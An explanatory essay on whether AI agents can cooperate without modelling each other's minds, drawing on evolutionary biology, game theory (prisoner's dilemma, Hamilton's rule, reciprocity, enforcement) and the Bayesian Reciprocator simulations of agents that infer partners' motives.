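# Can AI agents cooperate reliably without modelling each other's minds?

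## What mindreading is, and what counts as robust cooperation

*Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) defines cooperation as the ability of a group to act together voluntarily for a common interest, even when selfish behaviour looks better to each member. Biologists study it in bacteria and ant colonies, social scientists in trade and treaties, and computer scientists in AI agents, which are programs that choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal and increasingly have to deal with other such programs. People who cooperate rely heavily on mindreading, which psychologists also call theory of mind. This means representing what another person believes, wants or intends, and using that to predict or judge what the person does. Ants and bacteria cooperate without it. Researchers disagree about whether incentives, relatedness and a well-designed environment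 could be enough for AI agents to cooperate reliably without it too.

Many bacteria live where iron is scarce, and secrete a small molecule that binds it. The molecule drifts, and neighbouring cells with the right receptor can take up the iron it carries. The cell that made the molecule has paid for it, and nothing inside that cell represents who will benefit. Compare two colleagues planning a job together. One asks whether the other has seen the client's latest figures, because the plan works only if she has. He is adjusting his behaviour to what she knows, and she may adjust hers to the fact that he asked. Both cases are cooperation, and there is a good deal of room between them. Four levels of social information use cover most of it:

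1. Fixed response. The agent does the same thing whatever its partner is like. Brosnan, Salwiczek and Bshary (2010), in *The interplay of cognition and cooperation*, give the example of *Stegodyphus* spiders, which catch prey too large for one spider. Each spider approaches because the web vibrates, and each pulls toward the nest. They share a nest, so the pulls add up, and no spider need attend to any other.
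2. Reaction to a partner's past acts. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies whatever the partner did last. It needs a memory of one move.
3. Partner inference. The agent works out its partner's strategy or type from a longer record and responds to that estimate. Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025), in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*, reanalyse an experiment in which a monkey played a guessing game against a computer. One of the programs calculated how likely the monkey was to make each choice given its previous four, and played against any bias it found. Nothing in the program stood for what the monkey wanted.
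4. Mindreading. The agent represents beliefs and goals, including the partner's beliefs about the agent itself. A self-driving car would do this if it estimated whether a pedestrian looking at a phone is aware of the car, an example from Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*.

### Where mindreading begins

People differ on what counts as mindreading. Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" very broadly, to mean that an agent's behaviour adequately takes into account what others will do. The prediction may be implicit in a policy shaped by evolution or trial-and-error learning. By this definition, tit-for-tat understands its partner and, at a stretch, so does the bacterium. Dafoe and colleagues reserve the term "theory of mind" for understanding mental states.

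Harré and colleagues adopt a finer scale from the archaeologist Marlize Lombard and the cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors. At order zero, instinct, reflex and conditioning account for everything an agent does. First-order agents have desires or beliefs but don't attribute them to others. At the second order, agent A attributes hidden mental states to agent B and uses them to explain B's behaviour. At the third, A also attributes to B some understanding of A's own mental states. Harré and colleagues add that no sharp line separates simple stimulus and response from awareness of others. Partner inference has no obvious place on this scale, because a partner's "type" is a hidden variable but not necessarily a mental one.

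*Cooperation, Cognition, and the Elusive Role of Joint Agency* (Downes, Forber and Shepherd, 2025) draws on an argument by the philosophers Stephen Butterfill and Elisabeth Pacherie that a creature unable to attribute mental states could still act jointly with others. It could do so if it could track their goals and if certain shortcuts usually held, for instance that whatever stands out to one of them stands out to the rest. Tracking a goal here means registering the outcome toward which a movement is heading, which doesn't require the idea that the mover wants anything.

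Whether AI agents can cooperate reliably without mindreading depends on where we draw this boundary. If any sensitivity to a partner's likely behaviour counts as mindreading, then hardly any conditional cooperation happens without it, which tells us little. If mindreading requires attributing beliefs, then bacteria already show that some cooperation happens without it. We still need to find out which problems the two middle levels can and cannot handle.

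Watching agents cooperate does not show which level they use. In Yellowstone, wolves' success at hunting elk rises with group size up to four, then stops rising because individuals hang back. Their success with bison, which can kill a wolf, rises up to eleven hunters and does not clearly fall after that. Downes and colleagues think the bison hunts suggest at least some elements of joint agency, though they grant that nobody has found explicit signalling between the wolves. Many of the same observations would also fit if each wolf simply reacted to the prey and to its packmates' positions. Brosnan and colleagues therefore insist that cognition must be demonstrated by experiment, not inferred from cooperative behaviour. Ten years later, *What matters for cooperation?*, a study of social relationships and cognition, still found little experimental work on which abilities cooperation requires.

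### Social dilemmas and coordination problems

In a social dilemma each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do worse if nobody cooperates. The standard two-player case is the prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues use, and the row player's payoff given first, it looks like this:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
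| **Defect** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

These numbers follow from the rule that cooperating costs the actor 0.5 and gives the partner 1.5. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of work on reputation, defines cooperation as a costly act whose benefit *b* to someone else exceeds its cost *c*, and the numbers fit that definition. A player earns 0.5 more by defecting, whatever the partner does, but if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 1 they would have had if both had cooperated.

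Perfect mindreading does not help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, because a self-interested player should defect whether the partner will cooperate or defect. Something else has to change the payoffs or who receives the help, such as repeated play, an enforceable agreement, or relatedness. Under Hamilton's rule, costly helping spreads when relatedness times the recipient's benefit exceeds the helper's cost.

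The same structure with many players is called the public goods problem. A public good takes resources to produce and benefits others nearby whether or not they contributed. The bacterium's iron-binding molecule is an example. An agent that benefits without contributing its share is called a cheat, or free-rider.

In a coordination problem, the agents want the same outcome but must fit their actions together to reach it. In the stag hunt, the usual example, two hunters who both go for the stag get 1 each, a hunter who goes for hare gets 0 whatever the other does, and one who goes for the stag alone loses 1.2. Hunting stag is therefore the better choice only if the chance that the partner does the same is above 1.2/2.2, or about 55 percent. The choice depends heavily on what each hunter expects the other to do, but that expectation need not come from mindreading. It can come from a message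 or from a convention like driving on the right. Downes and colleagues point out that populations in evolutionary models regularly arrive at stag hunting once the modeller adds simple signals or makes similar agents meet more often than they would by chance.

Reasoning about other minds can also destroy cooperation. Suppose two players will play the prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In the tenth round, both defect because there is no later round to affect. Cooperating in the ninth round therefore can't change what happens in the tenth, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. For cooperation to unravel all the way to the first round, it isn't enough that both players know the length of the game. Each must also know that the other knows it, know that the other knows that they know it, and so on for as many steps as there are rounds. Dafoe and colleagues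 note that with shallower mutual knowledge, the unravelling can't reach the first round.

### Learning agents and ablation

Much of the evidence on AI comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. It observes some or all of the state of its environment, acts, sees the new state, and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over time it shifts toward actions that bring more reward in the long run. In multi-agent reinforcement learning several agents do this at once, so that each one's learning changes the conditions the others face. Barfuss and colleagues give an idealised form of one common learning rule:

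new probability of an action = old probability × exp(*α* × *δ*) / *Z*

Here *δ* is the average difference between the return from an action in a given state and the return the agent expected, *α* is the learning rate, and *Z* scales the probabilities so that they add up to one. The partner's behaviour enters the rule only through *δ*. Such a learner can adapt closely to its partner without having any model of it, but the rule doesn't guarantee that it will end up cooperating. The agents also usually have no single action labelled "cooperate", so they have to discover what cooperating would consist of.

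An ablation is an experiment that removes one component of a system to see what it contributed. A researcher might take out the part of an agent that predicts its partner's next move, train the agent again, and compare the scores. If cooperation collapses, that design depended on the component. A different design might have cooperated just as well without it, so a single ablation is weak evidence that partner models are necessary in general. It is much better evidence that a particular agent succeeded for the reason its designers thought it did.

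### What robustness means

A cooperative arrangement can be reliable in one respect and fragile in another, so it makes sense to test each separately.

The mildest test of cooperation is whether it survives errors, such as an agent's mistake or a lost message. Tit-for-tat is well regarded here because it returns to cooperation as soon as its partner does, whatever happened earlier. Against a copy of itself, though, a single mistake has lasting effects. If A defects by accident, B retaliates in the next round while A, copying B's previous move, cooperates. They swap roles in the round after that, and keep alternating until a second accident happens to break the pattern.

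A harsher test is whether free-riders spread when a few of them enter a population of cooperators. Leguminous plants can resist such cheats without a brain. They house bacteria in root nodules and feed them in return for nitrogen, but some bacterial strains take the food and fix little nitrogen. In experiments by Toby Kiers and coworkers, which Brosnan and colleagues describe, plants grew new roots where nitrogen fixation was high and cut back growth where it was low. The plant doesn't need memory or the ability to recognise individuals, because the bacteria stay in place and it can respond to their location instead. The penalty is crude, since a productive strain that shares a nodule with cheats suffers along with them. The mechanism would probably fail if the bacteria could move freely.

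Pairing agents with unfamiliar partners tests whether they have learned to cooperate or only learned their usual partners' habits. A team that has trained together for months can coordinate well using habits that no newcomer shares. Dafoe and colleagues make a related distinction between sustaining cooperation and reaching it. Experience helps agents sustain cooperation, but to reach it they must imagine an arrangement they have never tried, or find it by chance.

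Agents also can't rely on experience when the environment changes, because payoffs shift or consequences start to arrive late. Barfuss and colleagues observe that reciprocity is hard to stabilise in large groups of mostly anonymous participants, and anyone who tries to keep track of them all needs more memory with each one who joins.

A partner that sets out to exploit is the hardest case because it finds out what rule the other agent follows and works around it, while a simple cheat just fails to reciprocate. Cleaner wrasse do something similar. These fish eat parasites off larger fish and sometimes take a bite of the client, but they behave better when other fish are watching, so what the onlookers see is a poorer guide to how the wrasse will treat them. Partner inference has the same weakness wherever the partner can shape the record of its own behaviour.

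### The main positions

The case against any general need for mindreading comes mostly from evolution. Downes and colleagues argue that complex cognition is not necessary for cooperation to evolve, or for some forms of joint action. They note that bacteria solve public goods problems, which are harder than the stag hunt. They also point to the many accounts of human origins in which cooperation drove the growth of human intelligence. If joint action already required that intelligence, it could not help explain how the intelligence arose. Their main opponent is the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who holds that truly joint action depends on rich capacities for shared intention found only in humans. Downes and colleagues concede that some sophisticated human cooperation needs a cognitive explanation. Their claim is about what can evolve over many generations under steady selection, and it leaves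 open how well a cooperator without complex cognition would cope with strangers in the short term.

Brosnan and colleagues ask why complex cognition evolved at all if simple cooperation suffices. They find that simple rules stop working chiefly when partners move about or benefits are delayed. Agents with mobile partners have to recognise and remember individuals. When a favour is returned late, the agent has to connect the two events and resist a smaller immediate gain. Simple learning from reward may then undermine cooperation, because an animal that feels the loss now and cannot link it to the later benefit will learn to stop helping. They suggest that this is why the most complex societies seem to occur either in organisms with little or no brain, held together by kinship, or in those with very large brains. If they are right, basic reinforcement learners may fall between these two groups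 and have the same difficulty, because they also learn from reward and usually discount the future.

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, offer a different answer, that intelligence is useful because other agents are intelligent. In their simulations with small neural networks, selection for good decisions in cooperative dilemmas favoured greater cognitive ability, and intelligent strategies in turn selected for still more intelligence.

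Harré and colleagues argue that mindreading adds flexibility. They describe a pea plant that, when attacked by fly larvae, releases chemicals that attract wasps, which kill the larvae. This arrangement works without any of the organisms understanding anything, but it can change only over evolutionary time, whereas a person can devise a new arrangement in an afternoon. For human groups, they cite work by Anita Woolley and coworkers, who found that a group's performance across many tasks was not strongly related to its members' average or highest intelligence. Groups tended to do better when their members were more socially sensitive and shared the conversation more evenly. Because the people studied could all read minds already, this correlation doesn't show how a group without that ability would perform.

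Harré and colleagues' own model has two agents stuck defecting in a prisoner's dilemma and a third that knows what the two want. Whenever a signal indicates that cooperation would be valuable, the third agent alters the payoffs so that each of the two does better by cooperating, and it collects a tenth of the proceeds. The two then cooperate because of the altered payoffs, and a fixed rule that made the same change on the same signal would work equally well. Harré and colleagues acknowledge that the model's formal description could fit an evolved network of plants and animals. Simulations of agents such as the Bayesian Reciprocator, which infers its partners' motives, test the value of mindreading more directly.

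Dafoe and colleagues, writing about what to build, list understanding as one of four cooperative capabilities, alongside communication, commitment and institutions. They say that, in principle, knowing a partner's strategy well enough is sufficient understanding for cooperation. In practice, an agent can rarely recover a strategy from behaviour alone, because there are too many possible strategies, nobody can observe one directly, and partners may have reasons to mislead. Dafoe and colleagues therefore advise looking for the causes of behaviour in preferences, private information and beliefs.

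The remaining capabilities can partly replace social understanding. A player who can make a binding promise to cooperate if and only if the other does solves the prisoner's dilemma without any insight into the other's character, and an institution can change the payoffs for everyone. Dafoe and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon's conjecture that changing the game in this way is the harder and more important problem. Whoever designs the rules still needs some social understanding, because they have to know what the players want and what they can do.

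## How cooperation can pay without any model of the partner

Bacteria keep secreting iron-binding molecules over generations, although a cell that stopped would save the resources needed to make them. The mathematical explanation depends on which agents contribute, which benefit, and how often contributors and non-contributors meet, and hardly at all on what happens inside a cell.

The simplest setting is the donation game, the form of the prisoner's dilemma used in the previous section. A helper gives up *c* to give the partner a larger benefit *b*. Suppose for now that helpers always help and non-helpers never do, and that each type becomes more or less common according to its average payoff.

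### Helpers that meet helpers

Suppose a share *p* of the population are helpers. If agents pair up at random, everyone meets a helper with probability *p* and receives *pb* on average. Only helpers lose *c* by helping, so they do worse than non-helpers by *c* and die out.

Now let like meet like more often than chance would have it, which biologists call assortment. *The evolution of zero-sum and positive-sum worldviews* sets out a standard model, in which a fraction *r* of the population meets its own type for certain and the rest meet at random. A helper then meets another helper with probability *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*, while a non-helper meets one with probability (1 − *r*)*p*. The average payoffs are:

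helper: *b*[*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] − *c*

non-helper: *b*(1 − *r*)*p*

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *rb* − *c*. Helpers therefore spread whenever *rb* > *c*, however common or rare they are. This is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who proposed it in 1964. With *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and helpers making up a fifth of the population, it works out like this:

| Relatedness *r* | Helper's chance of meeting a helper | Helper's payoff | Non-helper's chance of meeting a helper | Non-helper's payoff | Helper's advantage |
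|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | −0.40 | 20% | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 1/4 | 40% | 0.20 | 15% | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 1/2 | 60% | 0.80 | 10% | 0.30 | +0.50 |

In this example, helping breaks even when relatedness (*r*) is 1/3, so a gene for helping full siblings (*r* = 1/2) would spread, but a gene for helping half-siblings (*r* = 1/4) would not.

The *r* in Hamilton's rule is the difference between a helper's chance of meeting a helper and a non-helper's chance of doing so. The derivation doesn't assume that partners are kin. van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, expresses relatedness as a covariance divided by a variance, which measures how well an individual's own genes for helping predict its partner's. Family ties produce this association, and so does limited movement, because the offspring of bacteria that don't move far end up beside copies of themselves. McGlothlin,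 Wolf and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative genetic versions of Hamilton's rule with empirical applications*, also include "greenbeard" genes, which let altruists identify one another directly.

Fletcher and Doebeli (2009), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, go further with a thought experiment. Two different genes, A and B, make their carriers produce the same enzyme, which burdens the producer and benefits its partner. An experimenter always pairs A carriers with B carriers, and non-producers with each other. No producer ever helps a carrier of its own gene, yet A and B both spread and the non-producers disappear. The helping genes spread because their carriers receive more help than non-carriers do, whoever provides it. Fletcher and Doebeli admit that the set-up is very artificial, since the experimenter does all the sorting. They think the real problem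 is finding what does the sorting in nature.

When assortment comes from staying close to home, neighbours who receive help may compete with the helper's other relatives for the same space. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, modelled pairs that gain something extra when both partners cooperate. In their simulations, less mixing raised relatedness but made cooperation harder to sustain, because local competition used up the gains. Putting similar agents next to each other therefore does not guarantee cooperation if they also compete for the same resources.

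### Repeated encounters

Unrelated agents can cooperate if they are likely to meet again. After each round of the donation game, let there be another with probability *w*, which gives 1/(1 − *w*) rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players help each other every time and earn (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) each. A constant defector who meets a tit-for-tat player takes *b* in the first round and nothing afterwards. In a population of tit-for-tat players, defection therefore fails to spread when

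(*b* − *c*)/(1 − *w*) > *b*, which rearranges to *w* > *c*/*b*.

With *c* = 1 and *b* = 3, the chance of another round must exceed 1/3. If it is 1/2, a tit-for-tat player earns 4 and a defector 3. If it is 1/4, the tit-for-tat player earns only 2.67, less than the defector's 3. Because no round is known in advance to be the last, players can't reason backwards from a final round to defecting in every round, as they could in the ten-round game.

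The condition shows that tit-for-tat can persist against constant defection once it is established, but not how it gets started, since a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors loses *c* to each new partner and gets nothing back. At *w* = 1/2, tit-for-tat does better than defection only if it already makes up more than half of a randomly mixing population. At *w* = 0.9, about 6 percent is enough, and a little assortment could supply that. The condition also leaves out mistakes and cleverer opponents.

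A tit-for-tat player has to notice whether its partner helped, remember that until the next round, and attach it to the right partner. Attaching it to the right partner is easy if the partner can't be swapped, hard if partners come and go, and impossible if a defector can return under a new name. The player doesn't have to work out *w*, because selection or trial-and-error training takes the place of that comparison. It also needs no beliefs about what its partner believes, because it responds only to the partner's moves, whether they come from a person, a program or a coin.

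Reciprocity and relatedness turn out to do much the same job. Fletcher and Doebeli describe tit-for-tat as a source of assortment, since it directs help toward those who help even when partners meet at random. McGlothlin and colleagues put both into one inequality. They use *ψ* for how strongly one partner's behaviour shapes the other's, with *ψ* = 1 for full tit-for-tat. For a pair, the condition for helping to evolve becomes

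*b*(*r* + *ψ*)/(1 + *rψ*) > *c*.

With *b* = 3 and *c* = 1, neither a relatedness of 1/4 nor a responsiveness of 1/4 is enough by itself. Together they bring the left-hand side to about 1.4, so helping spreads. McGlothlin and colleagues add that help that evolves through reciprocity alone is better described as mutual benefit than as altruism, because the helper recovers its cost on average.

### Making cheating pay less

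Enforcement lowers the payoff from cheating. In the donation game, a cheat saves *c*. If others catch a cheat with probability *q* and then take away *f*, the cheat loses *qf* on average, so helping is the better choice when *qf* > *c*. With *c* = 1 and one cheat in four caught, the penalty must be larger than 4. The cheat doesn't have to understand or foresee the penalty, because cheating does worse than helping over enough generations or training runs.

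Ågren, Davies and Foster (2019), in *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, define enforcement as any action that evolves at least partly because it reduces the selfishness an individual experiences. This is the sum of its partners' selfishness, with each partner weighted by how strongly the two interact. An enforcer can deal less with selfish partners, as the bobtail squid does. The squid uses glowing bacteria to hunt and hide, and it keeps out strains that grow without producing light. An enforcer can also make its partners less selfish. American fruit flies took less than 40 years to evolve a way to silence the P element, a stretch of DNA that copies itself around the genome at the fly's expense.

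The case that enforcement is central to cooperation rests largely on how widely it occurs. Ågren and colleagues found examples in genomes, cells, bodies, animal societies and partnerships between species, including worker policing in insects. Kin selection, the spread of genes through help to relatives, can't explain cooperation between a fig tree and a wasp. Fig trees can abort fruit that contains the larvae of wasps that failed to pollinate, and the fig species that do this most readily have wasps that pollinate more often. Ågren and colleagues also built mathematical models, each based on a particular biological case. In all of them, selfishness undermined cooperation when there was no enforcement, and enforcement evolved under a wide range of conditions, though it could be weaker or fail to evolve if it was very burdensome.

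As Ågren and colleagues acknowledge, a survey of this kind can include only systems in which someone has looked for enforcement. It may also undercount enforcement, because enforcement that works well leaves little cheating to observe. The fig comparison is better evidence because it relates the strength of enforcement to the amount of cooperation, but it is still a correlation across species. The definition of enforcement is also broad enough to include tit-for-tat, immune responses and damaged cells that kill themselves before they can become cancerous, which makes it easier to find enforcement everywhere. Engelhardt and Taborsky accepted the main claim but objected to the broad use of "enforcement" and to the lack of a distinction between manipulation by helping and by harming. Ågren and colleagues rejected both objections in a 2020 reply. For bacteria, however, West and Griffin (2024),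 in *Microbial Primer*, consider kin selection probably the most common explanation for cooperation and enforcement relatively rare.

Enforcers usually give something up to enforce cooperation, so their behaviour also needs explaining. In one of the models by Ågren and colleagues, replicating molecules share a primitive cell. Their common interest in the cell's survival is too weak to produce much cooperation directly, but strong enough to favour molecules that suppress selfish ones, and cooperation follows. Mohlin, Rigos and Weidenholzer (2023) point out in *Emergence of specialized third-party enforcement* that anyone powerful enough to punish cheats may also be powerful enough to take resources and give nothing in return. In their model, a reputation system solves this by letting enforcers sanction other enforcers who fail to punish. This requires a record of each enforcer's behaviour,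 which is much more information than tit-for-tat uses.

### Help as a by-product

Some help is a by-product of what the helper would do anyway, so it needs no protection. Dung beetles live on elephant dung, but elephants don't produce it for the beetles' benefit. West and Griffin therefore reserve the word "cooperation" for traits that selection favours at least partly because they benefit someone else. By-product help can be very dependable while the helper's interests stay the same. An AI agent that stores a file for its own use may save other agents a download, but they can't count on the file being there once the first agent no longer needs it.

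Contributing to a public good can benefit the contributor if it gets back more than it puts in. Suppose an agent gives up 1 unit to produce 3, which it splits equally with its partner. It gets 1.5 back, so it gains 0.5 by contributing, whatever its partner does. If only one of the two contributes, the free-rider still does better, with 1.5 against 0.5. Fletcher and Doebeli show that when groups form at random, contributors do better on average across the population. If every pair contained exactly one contributor, free-riders would win, because selection favors agents that do better than others. A reinforcement learner would learn to contribute in either case, because it compares only the payoffs of its own options.

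### The dispute over inclusive fitness

Inclusive fitness is an individual's own reproduction, excluding the part due to its neighbours, plus its effects on others' reproduction, weighted by relatedness. Hamilton's rule applies this to a single trait. Almost everyone accepts that relatedness can favour helping, but biologists disagree about how generally the rule holds. Van Veelen quotes one view that the rule "almost never holds" and another that inclusive fitness is as general as natural selection.

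The original rule runs into trouble when the effects of helping don't simply add up. If *c* = 1, *b* = 3 and *r* = 1/4 as before, but each partner gets an extra 0.5 when both help, helping spreads only if more than a third of the population already helps. The rule can't produce this threshold with fixed values of *b* and *c*.

The usual answer is to redefine *b* and *c* as the slopes of a straight-line statistical fit to one generation's data. The rule then always gets the direction of change right. Allen, in *Evolutionary Biology*, a 2025 commentary on van Veelen's work, objects that the direction was known before anyone fitted the line, so the method predicts nothing new. If the real effects are curved, the slopes also reveal little about why the trait spread. In van Veelen's version, the rule gains further terms when the biology calls for them. Here it becomes

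*rb* + [*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*]*d* > *c*,

where *d* is the extra benefit when both partners help. The values of *b*, *c* and *d* now stay constant as the population changes, and the threshold of one third follows from the formula.

Defenders reply that the theory can already handle such cases. Wild and West list several ways to do this, including adding a term and assuming that selection is weak, and they consider inclusive fitness a very useful approximation even where effects aren't additive. A reviewer of van Veelen's paper thought it might be a step toward reconciliation, but doubted that biologists could measure all the additional quantities. Van Veelen answered that existing tests of the redefined rule are misconceived because the rule can't fail. He also said that higher relatedness can still be expected to bring more cooperation in many circumstances.

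Wild and West were mainly answering different critics, Fromhage and Jennions, who argued that inclusive fitness wrongly leaves out offspring that an individual raises with others' help. Their alternative, "folk inclusive fitness", includes those offspring. According to Wild and West, this counts the same help twice. For example, a gene might make its carriers give up *c* to provide *b* to full siblings. A carrier's own reproduction then changes by *b*/2 − *c*, because its siblings often carry the gene and help in return. Adding another *b*/2 for the help it gives makes the total *b* − *c*, so altruism appears to spread whenever *b* > *c*. In population genetics, the condition is *b*/2 > *c*. At *c* = 1 and *b* = 1.5, the gene therefore spreads under the first condition but not the second. Fromhage and Jennions recognised the double counting and proposed a correction, which compares the outcome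 with what would have happened if only the actor had behaved differently.

Part of the dispute is about terminology. West and Griffin regard "assortment" as another term for kin selection, while Fletcher and Doebeli regard kin selection as one way to produce assortment. Why Evolution Is True's *How does altruism evolve?* (2020) describes a review of published models in which Kay, Keller and Lehmann concluded that population structure favours altruism only where it creates relatedness that satisfies Hamilton's rule. Both camps agree that helpers must receive more help than non-helpers. The assortment version is easier to apply to AI agents because they have no parents.

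### What relatedness could mean for AI agents

In animals, a shared gene tends to make two relatives behave alike and also gives each a stake in the other's reproduction. In software, one can occur without the other. Two AI agents could be related because they run the same code, because they receive the same reward, or because the success of one spreads the policy of both.

Agents that share code make correlated choices. Skyrms's *Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* shows that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory is the right formalism for expected fitness when encounters are correlated. In Jeffrey's theory, the value of an act depends on the outcomes expected given that the agent performs it. Helping therefore has the higher expected payoff when *rb* > *c*, where *b* is the payoff an agent gains from being helped, *c* is the payoff it gives up by helping,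 and *r* is the probability that the partner helps if the agent helps minus the probability that the partner helps if the agent doesn't.

Suppose the buyer and the seller of a used van each have an assistant built on the same model. The assistants don't share a reward, and each tries to get the best result for its own user. Each can reveal its user's real deadline, which loses that user 1 point in bargaining power and gains the other user 3 points in saved time. Because the assistants tend to react alike, when one reveals its user's deadline, the other does too 80 percent of the time, and when one withholds it, the other still reveals 30 percent of the time. A user therefore gets 1.4 points on average when their assistant reveals the deadline and 0.9 when it withholds it. But an assistant that treats the other's choice as already settled will withhold, because revealing would then only lose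 its user a point. Whether it should treat its own choice as evidence about the other's is a question for decision theory, and proposals such as the similarity equilibrium depend on the answer.

The correlation can also do harm. *Social niche construction and evolutionary transitions in individuality* notes that matching like with like stabilises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but not in every two-player game. If two identical delivery robots reach a single charging point at the same moment, one should go first while the other waits, but robots that always choose alike will both go or both wait.

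Agents can share a reward without sharing code. Two robots from different manufacturers do so if their owner scores both on the total number of parcels they move. *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) replaces reproductive success with the rate at which an agent completes its tasks, and derives relatedness from the agents' tasks and goals. *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) extends the idea to safety, so that an agent may accept more risk to protect a more critical neighbour. Here relatedness, *r*, is the weight an agent gives to another's success. At *r* = 1 both agents are maximising the same total and the social dilemma disappears, although they may still have trouble coordinating. To follow this rule, an agent has to estimate how much its help is worth to its neighbour, which requires knowing about the neighbour's task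 but not its beliefs.

Joint selection depends on how developers decide which policies to keep. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) applies the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, to a population of AI programs. Leaving mutation aside, the average level of a trait rises if programs with more of it leave more copies. If a developer fills each team with copies of one policy and keeps the best team's policy, a robot that gives up some of its own score for its teammates helps to spread its own policy. Experiments with evolved robots have used this kind of relatedness among teammates to test Hamilton's rule. If the developer mixes policies within teams and keeps the best individual scorers, free-riding spreads.

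The two assistants in the van sale could be under joint selection even though they share no reward. If the company that supplies both keeps whichever version leaves buyers and sellers better off on average, it will choose the version that always reveals deadlines, which earns 2 per user, over the one that never does, which earns 0. If users in a mixed market instead choose between versions based on their own individual results, the version that withholds deadlines earns 1 more against any given partner and takes over.

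## Simulations in which agents that infer motives do better

The conditions for cooperation in the previous section apply to bacteria and people alike, because they leave out what the players think. Much of evolutionary game theory leaves this out too. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes the theory as neutral at best on whether players understand the game or attribute goals and beliefs to each other. Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, tried to measure what a player gains by making such attributions. They designed a player that infers its partners' motives, the Bayesian Reciprocator, and made it compete with players that don't. It won under most of the conditions they tried, and this result is probably the strongest formal case for mindreading so far.

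### The Bayesian Reciprocator

A Bayesian Reciprocator values another player's payoff only as far as it believes that the other player is a Bayesian Reciprocator too. Its utility, the quantity it tries to maximise, is

*U* = *R* + *B*₁*R*₁ + *B*₂*R*₂ + …

Here *R* is the player's own payoff, *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the other players' payoffs, and *B*₁ is the probability the player assigns to player 1 having the same utility function as itself. A player with every *B* fixed at 0 would be purely selfish, and one with every *B* fixed at 1 would be an unconditional altruist.

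Suppose a Reciprocator can give up 1 to provide a partner with 3. Giving changes its utility by 3*B* − 1, so it gives when *B* is above 1/3. *B* starts at 1/2, so a Reciprocator gives to strangers. If *B* falls to 0.2, giving is worth −0.4 and it stops. A Reciprocator gives because it cares about partners who seem to care in the same way. It isn't trying to get something back, since the formula has no term for later rounds.

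After each action it sees, it revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule:

new belief in a type ∝ old belief in that type × probability that this type would have acted this way

Take a Reciprocator, Bob, who meets Alice. As in the simulations, he starts with a 50 percent belief that she is a Reciprocator and splits the rest equally between the other types, here altruist and selfish. Suppose players do the opposite of what they intend 5 percent of the time. Bob's beliefs then change like this:

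| What happens | Reciprocator | Altruist | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before Alice acts | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Alice gives | 65.5% | 32.8% | 1.7% |
| Alice refuses | 9.1% | 4.5% | 86.4% |
| Bob refuses first, then Alice refuses | 65.5% | 1.7% | 32.8% |
| Bob refuses first, then Alice gives | 9.1% | 86.4% | 4.5% |

Alice's refusal counts heavily against her if Bob did nothing to prompt it, but in her favour if he has just refused, perhaps by accident. His refusal made him look selfish, and a Reciprocator in her place would also have refused. To recognise this, Bob has to represent what Alice believes about his motives. If he only counted her gifts, he would treat her refusal the same way in both cases.

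Alice's beliefs also depend on what she thinks Bob believes, and so on without end. Modellers often stop after a few levels, but the number of models still grows exponentially with depth and the resulting beliefs can be unstable. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues instead assume that players who watch the same event know that they have both seen it. Each pair then needs only one shared set of beliefs, which is what an outsider would conclude from the events they have both seen. Alice and Bob each use it to work out what the other thinks of them. If all events are private to the players involved, or all are public, the number of sets grows only in proportion to the number of players. If different groups see different events, it can reach 2 to the power of the number of players, which is 1,024 for ten players and over a billion for thirty.

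### Competition with selfish players and fixed rules

People rarely face exactly the same decision twice, so Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues wrote a Game Generator that never repeats a game. In each game, one player can do nothing or choose from a list of ways to help one or two others. In the main runs, helping lowered the giver's payoff by 1 on average and raised the receiver's by 6. No option is labelled "cooperate", so players can't use tit-for-tat.

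The population had ten players, each a Reciprocator, a selfish player or an altruist. The mix of types changed by a Moran process, a standard model of selection in small populations. At each step, a randomly chosen player copied another player's type, and players with higher payoffs were more likely to be copied. Once in a thousand steps, the player switched to a random type instead.

When pairs met only once or twice and nobody else could watch, selfish players dominated. When pairs met three or more times, Reciprocators were the most common type. With nine meetings per pair, they remained so as long as players' actions went wrong less than 30 percent of the time.

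In another version, no pair met twice but everyone could watch. The Reciprocator needed no modification, because a gift between two other players is also evidence about the giver. Cooperation survived action errors of over 20 percent, but selfish players took over once observers misread 7.5 percent of what they saw. Misreading does much more damage because the Reciprocator keeps its reasoning manageable by assuming that everyone holds the same beliefs. When Alice makes a mistake, everyone sees it and draws the same conclusion. When only Bob misreads her, his beliefs diverge from everyone else's, but he goes on assuming that they match.

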